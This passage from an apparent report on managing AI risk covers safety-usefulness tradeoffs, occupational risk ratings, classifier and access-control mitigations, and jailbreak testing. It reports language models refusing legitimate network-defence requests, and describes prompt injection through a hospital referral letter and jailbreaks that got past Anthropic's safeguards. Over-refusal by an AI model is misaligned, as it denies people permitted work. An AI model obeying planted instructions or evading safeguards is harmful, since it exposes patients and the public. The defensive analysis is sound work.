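Other attempts have succeeded. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a new version of Anthropic's filters. Testers found 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, down from 0.019, while the share of ordinary requests refused fell from 0.073% to 0.050% and the computation required fell by more than 96%. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method at OpenAI that multiplies each answer's helpfulness by its safety to set the reward. A dangerous answer receives no reward, however useful it is, and a safe partial answer receives more than a refusal. In a controlled comparison, this method made answers safer when a request could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and made the safe answers more helpful.

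The two frontiers are connected, because changing one system's settings can move a task across the risk frontier. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues for this reason that safety and usefulness mostly do not conflict. It gives the example of CaMeL, a defence that stops attackers from using an agent to extract data. An agent completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with CaMeL and 84% without it. If a bank would never let the undefended agent near customer accounts, its choice for that work is between the defended agent and no agent. But on tasks that involve no secrets, the seven-point loss brings no benefit, and the paper predicts the extra deployment rather than measuring it.

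### How much usefulness a developer will give up

In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control, describes two ways to make a developer's systems safer. Better safety technology pushes the frontier between safety and usefulness outward. With a larger "safety budget", the developer gives up more usefulness and moves along the frontier. Redwood assumes in this model that the developer picks the measures that give the most safety for the usefulness lost.

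The assumption is reasonable for a developer that takes the risks seriously but is in a hurry, perhaps because it fears what would happen if a rival caught up. It also holds for a less concerned developer that will make limited concessions, if people who understand the risks choose them. Employees who might otherwise resign could have this influence.

The model works badly when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. Suppose a developer can adopt only one of two measures, each of which would make a system 2% less useful. One would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 30%, but outsiders couldn't see it. The other would cut the risk by only 5%, but an inspector could easily verify it. A developer that mainly wants to satisfy the inspector will choose the second, and being willing to give up more usefulness might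 only lead it to add more measures of the same kind. Redwood Research therefore recommends judging a proposed measure partly by how likely a company is to adopt it, which depends on more than how much usefulness it sacrifices.

The right budget also depends on what the two axes measure. Redwood Research suggests, as one option, defining safety as the chance that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe, and usefulness as the chance that nobody else causes one. Both axes then have the same unit, and a developer that already trades them one for one has no reason to raise its budget, because gaining another point of safety would mean losing more than a point of usefulness. If usefulness means speed or revenue, there is no natural exchange rate, so two people can agree on where the frontier lies and still disagree about which point on it to choose.

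### Rating 609 computing tasks

In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues tried to map the risk frontier for a whole field. They took all 609 tasks listed for 27 computer occupations in O\*NET, a United States database of job descriptions. They had six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, compare an expert working with a language model to the same expert working alone.

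Each model rated every task from 0 to 5 for reward and for risk. Reward is the time or money saved at the same quality, after allowing for the expert's checking. Risk is the increase in the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk of 2 or less means an expert can easily catch or fix the problem, and a risk of 4 or more means the danger is high and hard to detect.

The researchers averaged the six ratings for each task, then took a weighted average over the tasks in each occupation. A task's weight is the product of its importance, relevance and frequency in O\*NET, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If task t has average risk R(t) and weight α(t), the occupation's risk is the sum of α(t) × R(t) over all its tasks, divided by the sum of the weights. They calculated the reward the same way.

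Occupations differed more in risk, which ranged from 1.50 to 4.16, than in reward, which ranged from 2.91 to 4.13. Risk exceeded reward for five occupations: information security engineers, information security analysts, penetration testers (who look for weaknesses by attacking a system with permission), digital forensic analysts and blockchain engineers. For eleven others, including computer programmers and web developers, reward exceeded risk by at least a point.

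| Occupation | Reward | Risk | Reward minus risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health informatics specialists | 3.71 | 3.58 | 0.13 |
| Document management specialists | 3.74 | 2.69 | 1.05 |

In a forecast based on reward alone, these two occupations would look equally suited to language models. With risk included, document management is clearly the better prospect, and health informatics is almost on the frontier. The six models' risk scores for health informatics had a standard deviation of 0.49, so a different set of raters could easily have reversed its lead of 0.13.

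Individual tasks fell into nine groups. Low means an average rating of 2 or less, high means 4 or more, and medium is anything in between.

| | Low reward | Medium reward | High reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1 | 34 | 39 | 74 |
| Medium risk | 4 | 224 | 233 | 461 |
| High risk | 3 | 70 | 1 | 74 |
| Total | 8 | 328 | 273 | 609 |

Chawla and colleagues call the 233 tasks with medium risk and high reward the "sweet spot". Only 39 tasks have low risk and high reward, which is better still. Anthropic's usage data are consistent with this, since eight of the ten computing tasks that people most often bring to Claude are in the sweet spot. However, frequent use doesn't show that using a model for these tasks is worth the risk.

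Of the 74 high-risk tasks, 70 have a medium reward and only one, gathering intelligence about weaknesses in computer systems, has a high reward. This pattern is partly due to the method, which counts the difficulty of checking a task twice. A task that is hard to check gets a lower reward because checking takes time, and a higher risk because errors slip through.

Even a favourable occupation includes tasks for which a deployer should not use a language model. Document management specialists, for example, monitor the security of document storage and copying, a task the models rated higher on risk than on reward. A deployer that approved a language model for the whole job would approve it for that task too.

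The results for health and law were much less favourable. Risk exceeded reward in 99 of 108 roles, including judges (risk 4.63, reward 1.81) and pharmacists (4.33 and 2.79). Most of the nine exceptions were administrative or support roles, such as paralegals and medical transcriptionists. Risk can also exceed reward because there is little to gain. Hospital orderlies have a modest risk of 2.18, but their reward is only 1.21 because much of their work is physical.

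Two features of the method may also have counted against health care. The risk scale starts at 0, so it has no score for a task in which the model makes patients safer, as at the hospital whose doctors, working alone, missed seven dose errors. The instructions to the models included an example in which a pharmacist's advice on medicines had a risk of 5. The researchers took their examples from outside the computer occupations to avoid influencing those scores, but if they reused the instructions for health roles, this example would have given the models part of the answer.

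### Why better models may not smooth the frontier

Chawla and colleagues argue that the risk frontier will stay uneven even if models become good at nearly everything. Their argument has four steps:

- Harm from a model's own errors tends to shrink as models improve.
- Harm from people who attack or misuse a model need not shrink, and may grow.
- Some tasks are much more exposed to attack than others.
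- The frontier can therefore stay uneven after models' abilities have evened out, and the two kinds of risk call for different remedies.

They class misinformation, discrimination, toxic output and privacy leaks as error-driven, and security breaches and malicious use as adversarial.

The claim about errors is broadly right, but progress has been slower than accuracy scores suggest. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially, but reliability improved only a little. They measured reliability by whether an agent repeats its successes, copes with reworded instructions and predicts when it is likely to be wrong. The newest models broke rules less often. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, found unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of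 cases, with no consistent relation to ability, though its safety tasks were written to provoke such actions.

Attacks differ from accidental failures because attackers look for flaws, while ordinary users come across them by chance. If a filter fails on one prompt in a million, it will fail about once in a million ordinary requests, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time. A more capable model may also be more useful to the attacker.

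Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, prove that an AI, however competent, cannot always give defenders all the help they need without doing the same for attackers, unless it can tell them apart. They model an attacker and a defender in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss and both can read the AI's advice. In almost all such games, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can work out the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations.

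In a simpler example of theirs, treasure is hidden in one of two places. Two players each search one place, and split the treasure if they both find it. With no advice, each can expect half. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, the defender's expected share rises to three quarters, because the attacker guesses wrong half the time. If it tells both, each expects half again.

Mattsson and colleagues also construct a game in which the AI helps the defender by publishing some facts and withholding others, so the result does not rule out every improvement. The weaknesses that testers found in Anthropic's filters also became rarer. The evidence supports the claim that adversarial risk need not fall as models improve, but it does not show that the risk will never fall.

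The ratings support the claim that tasks differ in exposure. Most of the models flagged malicious use in all 74 high-risk tasks but in only 12% of low-risk ones. Misinformation differed much less between the two groups, appearing in all the high-risk tasks and about 90% of the low-risk ones. But Chawla and colleagues collected ratings for a single period, so their data cannot show how either kind of risk changes as models improve.

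The division is still useful for choosing remedies. For error-driven risks, Chawla and colleagues recommend better testing, tools and workflows, which reduce mistakes or make them easier to catch. For adversarial risks, they recommend stress testing, security engineering, access control and monitoring. A deployer can begin by asking whether a harm would still happen if nobody were trying to cause it. A wrong dose would, so the hospital can estimate how often from a thousand past cases. It can't estimate the danger of an instruction hidden in a referral letter this way, because someone has to plant the instruction and a thousand letters written in good faith wouldn't contain one.

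Most tasks carry both kinds of risk, and either can lead to the same harm. A model can leak patient records by including them in the wrong letter or because a thief tricks it into revealing them. The hospital should therefore apply the division to each way harm could occur, not to whole tasks.

### What the ratings can and cannot establish

Chawla and colleagues asked six experts to check 90 of the tasks. The experts agreed with 97.2% of the reward scores and 92.6% of the risk scores, but they had already seen the models' average scores and a summary of the models' reasons. People tend to accept a plausible number they have already seen, so experts who rated the tasks blind might have agreed less. The researchers had also adjusted their instructions to make the six models agree with each other as much as possible, so the models' agreement is weaker evidence that the ratings are right.

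The models still differed in the level of risk they assigned. Across all 609 tasks, Qwen3-80B gave an average risk of 2.22 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 3.63. Their average rewards were close, at 3.61 and 3.79, so reward exceeded risk by 1.39 points in Qwen's ratings but only 0.16 in Gemini's. Many tasks inside the frontier by Qwen's ratings would be outside it by Gemini's. The models may also share a bias. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models overestimate their ability to complete tasks, which could inflate the reward ratings. However, all six raters date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may save more time than these ratings suggest.

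A separate survey of workers, who had not seen the ratings, provides better support. Across 144 of the tasks, the models' estimate of reward minus risk was lower where workers reported that a task needed more expertise or involved more uncertainty. The workers described their tasks but did not estimate harm, so the survey supports the rough order of the tasks but not the position of the frontier.

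Subtracting risk from reward is also a problem because both scales are ordinal, meaning they rank tasks without fixing the distance between steps. One point of risk may not be as bad as one point of reward is good. Suppose a task has a reward of 4 and a risk of 3, for a net score of 1. At one company, that reward might be worth £10,000 a year and that risk might mean £5,000 of expected harm, so the task is worth doing. At another company with more sensitive data, a risk of 3 might mean £50,000 of expected harm, so the task would lose £40,000 a year with the same net score.

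Document management has a slightly higher reward and a lower risk than health informatics, so ranking it higher doesn't require subtracting risk from reward. Such comparisons are more reliable than claiming that a particular occupation has crossed the frontier, though averaging the ratings still assumes that the steps within each scale are equal.

Averages can also hide rare disasters. Suppose a job consists of resetting passwords, with a weight of 0.6 and a risk of 1, and restoring data after a disaster, with a weight of 0.05 and a risk of 5. The job's average risk is about 1.3, because a rare task gets little weight however dangerous it is. Chawla and colleagues call their average an optimistic baseline because it ignores how a failure in one task can spoil others. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere cannot hide an occasional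 catastrophe. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) instead lists up to five scenarios for each of 2,078 job tasks and labels each scenario by severity. A rare disaster can remain visible on such a list, although a single small model wrote all 8,356 scenarios.

In the study by Chawla and colleagues, backing up data and recovering it after a disaster received 3.17 for both reward and risk. The experts disputed this rating more than any other, and some put the risk higher. Suppose an agent that manages a company's backups saves £200,000 a year but has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of destroying the data and every copy, at a cost of £1 billion. The expected loss is £500,000 a year, so the task is well outside the frontier. Yet the company would have a 99.85% chance of seeing only savings in the first three years.

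More experience would hardly help, because the agent breaks even at a 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster a year, and the company would need about 15,000 years without a disaster to be 95% confident that the true chance was lower. Limiting the damage is much easier. If the company kept a copy offline, where the agent could not reach it, and so reduced the worst loss to £10 million, the expected loss would fall to £5,000 a year. Leaving aside the cost of the copy, the agent would then be worth using at any chance of disaster below 1 in 50 a year.

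## Matching mitigations to risks

Targeted mitigation means identifying how a model could lead to a harm, finding the step that is easiest to block, and choosing a measure that blocks it. The organisation then tests the measure and estimates the residual risk. For example, an offline copy keeps a backup agent's mistake from causing permanent data loss, even though the agent is no less likely to make the mistake.

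### Blocking a path at its easiest step

At the hospital described earlier, an outsider could hide instructions in a referral letter to make the model leak patients' records. For this to work, the outsider has to send the letter, the hospital's software has to pass it to the model, and the model has to follow the instructions. The model must also be able to open other patients' records and send them somewhere.

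The hospital can't stop people from writing letters, and the model has to read them to be useful. Training a model to ignore hidden instructions helps but does not always work. The last two steps are much easier to block. A model that drafts discharge letters needs only one patient's record at a time and never needs to send an email, so the hospital can remove its access to other records and to email with little effect on its work.

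To test the measure, the hospital could plant harmless instructions in 500 old letters. Suppose the model tries to follow 40 of them, or 8%, but no record leaves the building. The measure would still not stop an instruction to change a medicine in the discharge letter, because that requires no email. If the model follows such instructions at the same rate, and the doctor who signs catches 80% of the altered letters, 1.6% of hostile letters will lead to a wrong letter reaching a patient. With ten hostile letters a year, that would happen about once every six years.

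Two of these figures are weak. The ten hostile letters are a guess, and the 80% is based on ordinary mistakes, whereas an attacker would try to make the change look plausible.

Developers have the same difficulty on a larger scale. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* set out a five-step plan for testing safeguards against misuse. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, apply the plan to an imaginary assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They measure protection by the time it costs an attacker:

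1. Specialists in the threat write a set of requests that someone following the path to harm would need answered.
2. Paid testers try to get those answers despite the safeguards, and the developer records how many each tester obtains and how long it takes. Where the real system would have banned the tester's account, the developer adds the time a ban would cost, which a separate team measures.
3. Experts estimate how long would-be attackers are willing to spend, and how their chance of success grows with time.
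4. The developer compares the risk without the assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one.
5. After release, the testing continues, and the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated risk reaches a limit set in advance.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a harmful project takes a novice 20 weeks without the assistant, 8 weeks with an unprotected one and 18 weeks with a protected one. Each year, 50 people would attempt the project if it took 8 weeks, 5 if it took 18 and 4 if it took 20, and one in a hundred of those who put in the time succeeds. The expected number of successes a year is then 0.04 without the assistant, 0.50 with the unprotected one and 0.05 with the protected one. The safeguards therefore cut the expected successes added by the assistant from 0.46 to 0.01 a year.

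If 10 people rather than 5 would spend 18 weeks, the added risk is 0.06, six times as high, and testing the model could not show which estimate is right. Clymer and colleagues also assume that the testers are more skilled than the attackers, and they limit their argument to novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so the risk from a well-funded group would need a separate estimate.

### How the main families of mitigation work and fail

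The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of the largest developers, groups the available measures by what they act on.

Some mitigations limit the knowledge stored in a model. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training text, or try to remove the knowledge after training, a technique known as unlearning. Because the protection is in the weights, it is one of the few that remain when people download a model. But much of the knowledge that could help someone make a weapon also helps others make vaccines, so heavy filtering makes a model worse at medicine. A model may also combine harmless facts to infer what the filters removed. Users can supply missing material, and further training can restore what unlearning removed.

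Training a model's behaviour changes how it tends to respond but leaves its knowledge intact. Developers can reward answers that people prefer, show the model good examples, or have another model grade its answers against written principles. The training influences every answer and adds little to the cost of running the model. However, the model keeps any harmful abilities it had, and an unusual request or further training can bring them out. Rewards can also teach unintended habits, such as writing long answers because graders score them highly. Too much training against harmful requests leads to over-refusal, in which the model rejects harmless requests as well.

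Classifiers are separate programs that check requests and answers, and some can stop an answer halfway through. An ordinary language model instructed to look for harmful content is the quickest to set up, but running one on every request is expensive. A model trained specifically for the job takes longer to build and usually costs less to run. A probe, which is a small calculation on the numbers inside the main model as it works, is cheaper still, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new model. Every classifier misses some harmful requests and flags some harmless ones, and making it stricter reduces the first error but increases the second.

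Simpler software can be a better choice for catching a model's own mistakes. Meta's CodeShield searches model-written code for known insecure patterns. It gives the same result every time but can miss weaknesses that depend on context. The hospital's block on doses above a fixed maximum is also consistent, but a dose below the maximum can still be wrong for a particular patient.

Limits on access determine who may use a model and what the model may reach. The developer can check identities and reserve some abilities for vetted users, or confine an agent to a closed environment and require a person's approval before it runs code. Limits on what a model can reach hold regardless of why the model misbehaves, so removing email protected the hospital even though the model followed 40 planted instructions. These limits also prevent some useful work, since an agent without email cannot answer patients.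 Identity checks fail when a vetted user is dishonest or loses control of an account.

A developer can monitor use over days or weeks to find patterns that a check on one conversation cannot show, then warn users, close accounts or inform the police. This response often comes only after somebody has received a harmful answer. Monitoring also requires the developer to keep records of what people wrote, which customers who handle classified or medical information might not allow.

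Protecting weights means securing buildings and networks against theft, since a thief could run the model without the developer's other safeguards. It does not prevent customers from misusing the product as sold.

People are still better than software at judging some ambiguous cases. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for example, authorised employees review some flagged content when the automatic filters' confidence is too low. But human review is slow, raises privacy problems and is prone to automation bias.

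A few measures act outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and health agencies can test wastewater for new pathogens. A developer can only support such work, but it protects people regardless of which model an attacker used.

### Checking ten million requests

A classifier that seems very accurate can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a developer receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and has a classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The developer could run the classifier on every request, or only on the 100,000 in a sensitive field such as virology, which include 90 of the harmful ones.

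| | All requests | Sensitive field only |
|---|---|---|
| Requests checked | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful requests stopped | 95 | about 86 |
| Harmful requests that get through | 5 | about 14 |
| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Share of flagged requests that are harmful | about 1% | about 46% |

Targeting removes 99% of the wrong flags and makes human review practical. At two minutes per flagged request, a reviewer would need about 340 hours for the broad version and 6 hours for the targeted one.

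Checking only requests within the field lets through nearly three times as many harmful ones. Ten of these are outside the field, and the broad classifier would have stopped nine or ten of them. But it would also have wrongly flagged roughly 1,000 more harmless requests for each one it stopped. Stopping them is not worth that many wrong flags if they are requests for spam, but it may be if any of them could lead to an epidemic.

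The example's assumptions also favour targeting in some ways. Harmless questions about virology resemble harmful ones more than questions about cookery do, so the rate of wrong flags should be higher inside the field. At 2%, the targeted classifier would wrongly flag about 2,000 requests, still far fewer than 10,000. The developer also needs a way to recognise requests in the field. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI uses a fast classifier that checks only the topic and passes sensitive requests to a second classifier that uses more compute. If such a filter missed one in twenty of the field's requests, about four more harmful ones would get through. Attackers who knew the field's boundary would try to keep their requests outside it.

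Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The company said at the launch that the model's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, defined harmless uses in detail, and retrained it. In August the new version cut blocked biology queries by about 85%, so that people could ask about their symptoms or lab results.

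Blocked queries go to a less capable model, so a wrong flag does less harm than a refusal would. But Fable 5 still sends requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to that model, so professional biologists cannot use Fable 5 for much of their research. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests but gave no figure. Outsiders can therefore tell how much usefulness the change restored, but not whether, or by how much, it reduced protection.

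In cybersecurity, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction by deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. It works like a safety buffer but applies to single requests rather than whole models. Many jailbreaks unlock only requests within the margin, not the dangerous material beyond it.

The export order of June 2026 followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The classifier probably reduced risk only slightly, because several less capable models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5.

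Anthropic and several partners have since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The technique in Amazon's report would score low on the first measure. A shared scale could help developers avoid adding a broad restriction in response to a minor flaw.

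Narrow targeting can also conflict with openness. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's apology for hiding some safeguards on Fable 5 from users. The company had hidden them because a visible safeguard has to be robust to probing by attackers, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce few false positives. Anthropic called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible.

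### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented tests of a safeguard are those of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard mainly against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic uses a language model to generate many examples of both from this list, along with translations, rewordings and known kinds of jailbreak, and trains the classifiers on them. When a new threat appears, the company can change the list and generate new examples.

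The mitigations target the universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field, because a novice would need help with many steps.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. The testers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. After more than 3,000 estimated hours of testing, none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to use as a product.

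A second version was much more practical. In an automated test on jailbreaks that differed from those in its training, it blocked over 95%, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and needed 23.7% more computing power. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. The human testers had not attacked this version, so the two sets of results do not show that one system was both robust and practical. Anthropic later reported that a participant in one of its bug bounty programmes had found a universal jailbreak.

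The original system used separate classifiers for requests and answers, but some answers look harmful only when read with the request. The 2026 successor uses one classifier that reads both together. This more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses but required 50% more compute, so Anthropic added a lightweight first stage. In the final design, a probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the full classifier. This is also a form of targeting, but it selects requests by how suspicious they look rather than by topic.

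*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports how many serious weaknesses testers found in each design. A weakness counted as serious if one method produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and those answers were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
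| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier (final design) | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final design adds only about 1% to the cost of running a large model such as Claude Opus 4, an eighth of what the previous design added. However, it refuses slightly more ordinary requests. Anthropic measured the refusals on a month of real traffic. Even a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals in 10 million requests.

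The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one serious weakness. At the earliest design's rate, they would have found between three and four in the same number of attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between rounds, which complicates the comparison. Still, four of the weaknesses in the earliest design let testers get answers to all eight questions, and nobody found a method that did so in the final design.

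The results also depend on who does the testing. In the paid programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the design with two ordinary classifiers. Experts outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. A result of "none found" therefore applies to attackers with about as much skill, time and equipment as the testers.

### Layers that fail together

Every measure fails sometimes, so developers combine several, an approach they call defence in depth. Suppose an unprotected model has a 2% risk each year of contributing to a serious attack. Training the model to refuse stops 80% of attempts, a classifier stops 90% of those that remain, and monitoring stops half of the rest before anyone can use the answers. If the layers fail independently, the risk falls from 2% to 0.4%, then to 0.04%, and then to 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000.

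Now suppose there is a 5% chance that a single weakness defeats both the training and the classifier, perhaps because the developer trained them on similar examples. When that happens, only monitoring is left, and the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then 95% of 0.02% plus 5% of 1%, or 0.069% (about 1 in 1,450). This is more than three times the first estimate, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the shared weakness.

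This changes which improvement is worth making. Halving the number of attempts the classifier misses would reduce the overall risk by only 14%. Halving the chance of the shared weakness would reduce it by 36%, and halving the number of attempts monitoring misses would reduce it by 50%. Although monitoring is the weakest layer on its own, it is the only one that still works when the other two fail together.

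Developers can look for shared weaknesses by testing layers together as well as separately. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their testers' prompts against different combinations. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding a classifier on requests reduced this to 2%, and adding another on answers reduced it to 0.5%. The classifier on answers stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the earlier layers, which is direct evidence that the two classifiers did not always fail together. The testers had designed these prompts for a strict system, often by softening the question, so the training to refuse might do better against blunter requests.

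Two layers of defense are more useful together if they work differently. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe combined with a classifier stopped more attacks than two classifiers did, and used less compute. The probe uses the main model's internal calculations while the classifier reads the text, and their errors overlapped less than those of two classifiers.

Testing the whole system can also reveal faults that aren't in any of the layers. During the first exercise, the classifier flagged the model's answers to one tester, but an error in the surrounding software let a short stretch of text through after each flag. As a result, the tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak.

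### A risk budget or a required list

A regulator that wants developers to use such measures can set a limit on risk or mandate the measures. Caputo and colleagues call the first approach a risk budget. The developer estimates a system's risk, works out how much each measure would reduce it and at what cost, and chooses any combination that brings the risk below the limit. Auditors check the result. Under a mandate, the regulator lists the measures that every system in a tier must have, whatever they cost.

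A budget lets developers use what they know about their own systems and gives them a reason to find cheaper protections. A fixed list can prevent this. For example, a law requiring the best design of early 2025 would have forced developers to run separate classifiers on requests and answers. It would have banned Anthropic's later design, which replaced those classifiers at a small fraction of the cost.

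But a budget depends on estimates that the developer has an interest in making low. Suppose the limit is a yearly risk of 0.05%. In the layered example, the training and the classifier together reduce the risk to 0.04% if they fail independently, so the developer could leave out monitoring. With the 5% chance of a shared weakness, the real risk would be 0.138%, nearly three times the limit. A rule requiring all three layers would halve that to 0.069%, without anyone estimating how the layers fail.

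Caputo and colleagues think that mandating specific mitigations may be better than setting a budget for harms while the science of mitigation is young, or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against risk. They suggest that protecting model weights from theft might be worth requiring at any cost. A regulator could combine the two approaches by mandating measures whose benefit is hard to measure, such as weight security, and setting a budget for harms where tests give usable numbers.

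### What experts expected to work

A regulator drawing up a list of measures would need to know which ones work, and for many of them the available evidence is opinion. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and bias and discrimination. Agreement varied with the risk, so each measure has a range of agreement levels.

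| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audit before release | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% |

The measures with the most support reveal risks rather than block them. An incident report prevents harm only if someone acts on it, as Anthropic did when it trained a new classifier after Amazon's researchers reported a flaw. Opinion on filtering varied much more from risk to risk than opinion on protecting whistleblowers. This would make sense if filters suit particular harms, while protecting whistleblowers may help expose any harm.

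The survey records what experts thought in late 2024, before Anthropic published its tests. Uuk and colleagues asked them to assume that the law required each measure, companies implemented it well and competent regulators oversaw it, so the answers are closer to a best case than a forecast. About 40% worked in universities and another 40% in nonprofits. Only six came from industry, where people are more likely to know what the measures cost and how they fail in practice.

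Anthropic's newer tests mostly concern filters, which are relatively easy to test because a tester either gets a forbidden answer or does not. Testing whether audits or incident reports prevent harm would mean comparing companies that do and do not use them. Serious incidents are rare, so the comparison could take years to show a difference.

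## Conflicts between reliability, security and conformity with social values

Most organisations want a language model to be reliable, secure and in conformity with social values, but a measure that improves one of these can damage another. Reliability means doing the intended task correctly and consistently in ordinary use. Security means resisting deliberate attack, theft and misuse. Conformity means how well the model's behaviour fits the law, norms and values of the people it affects. Filters, monitoring and limits on access, for example, make a model harder to abuse but can hinder people with legitimate purposes.

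Testers measure reliability on ordinary tasks with known answers, counting how often the system is right, how often it is right on every repeated attempt, and how often it declines a task it should have done. To measure security, they have attackers target the system and usually report the share of attacks that succeed within a given number of attempts. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which attackers planted instructions in material that an agent would read. With 15 attempts per scenario, they succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

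Conformity with social values has no agreed set of correct answers, so testers have to choose a standard. Yuan and colleagues used two when they compared responses to sensitive requests. An automated grader applied OpenAI's written policy, while human reviewers who had not seen the policy used their own judgement. The results were similar, but they could have differed, because a system can follow its developer's policy perfectly and still break a local law or offend its users.

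A system can meet any two of the aims and fail the third:

| Meets | Fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and security | Conformity | A hiring tool accurately predicts whom a firm's managers would choose, and applicants cannot trick it, but the managers prefer men |
| Reliability and conformity | Security | A hospital's letter-writing system makes few mistakes and treats patients fairly, but obeys instructions that an outsider hid in a referral |
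| Security and conformity | Reliability | A benefits chatbot resists attack and protects privacy, but often gives the wrong deadline |

Testing for two of the aims would not reveal the fault in the third. The hiring tool would even score high on accuracy, because the past decisions used to test it contain the same bias.

### Refusing legitimate work

Over-refusal is the clearest conflict between reliability and security. People who defend computer networks have to discuss attacks, so their requests look much like an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made while defending networks against professional attackers in an American college competition. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Refusal rates were 0% for log analysis, 34.3% for malware and 43.8% for system hardening (closing a system's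 weak points).

The models refused students more often when the students explained that they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the defending team or the sanctioned competition, and 11.6% of the rest. Students may have explained themselves mainly when they wanted something sensitive, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because the refusal rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove the explanation. Part of this fall could be chance, since a model may answer a request the second time even if nobody changes it.

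A model has some reason to distrust users who say they are security defenders. Anyone can type "I'm on the blue team", and attackers often do. If that claim were enough to get an answer, refusals would not stop attackers. But real defenders have no way to prove the claim in a chat window.

Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer ones do better on general tests. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave six models 5,914 harmless prompts in August, most of them from published tests of over-refusal. The older tests left little room for improvement. But models can still refuse too often in specialised work. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models a court or law firm could run on its own machines also refused more often when a request about criminal law invoked legal authority.

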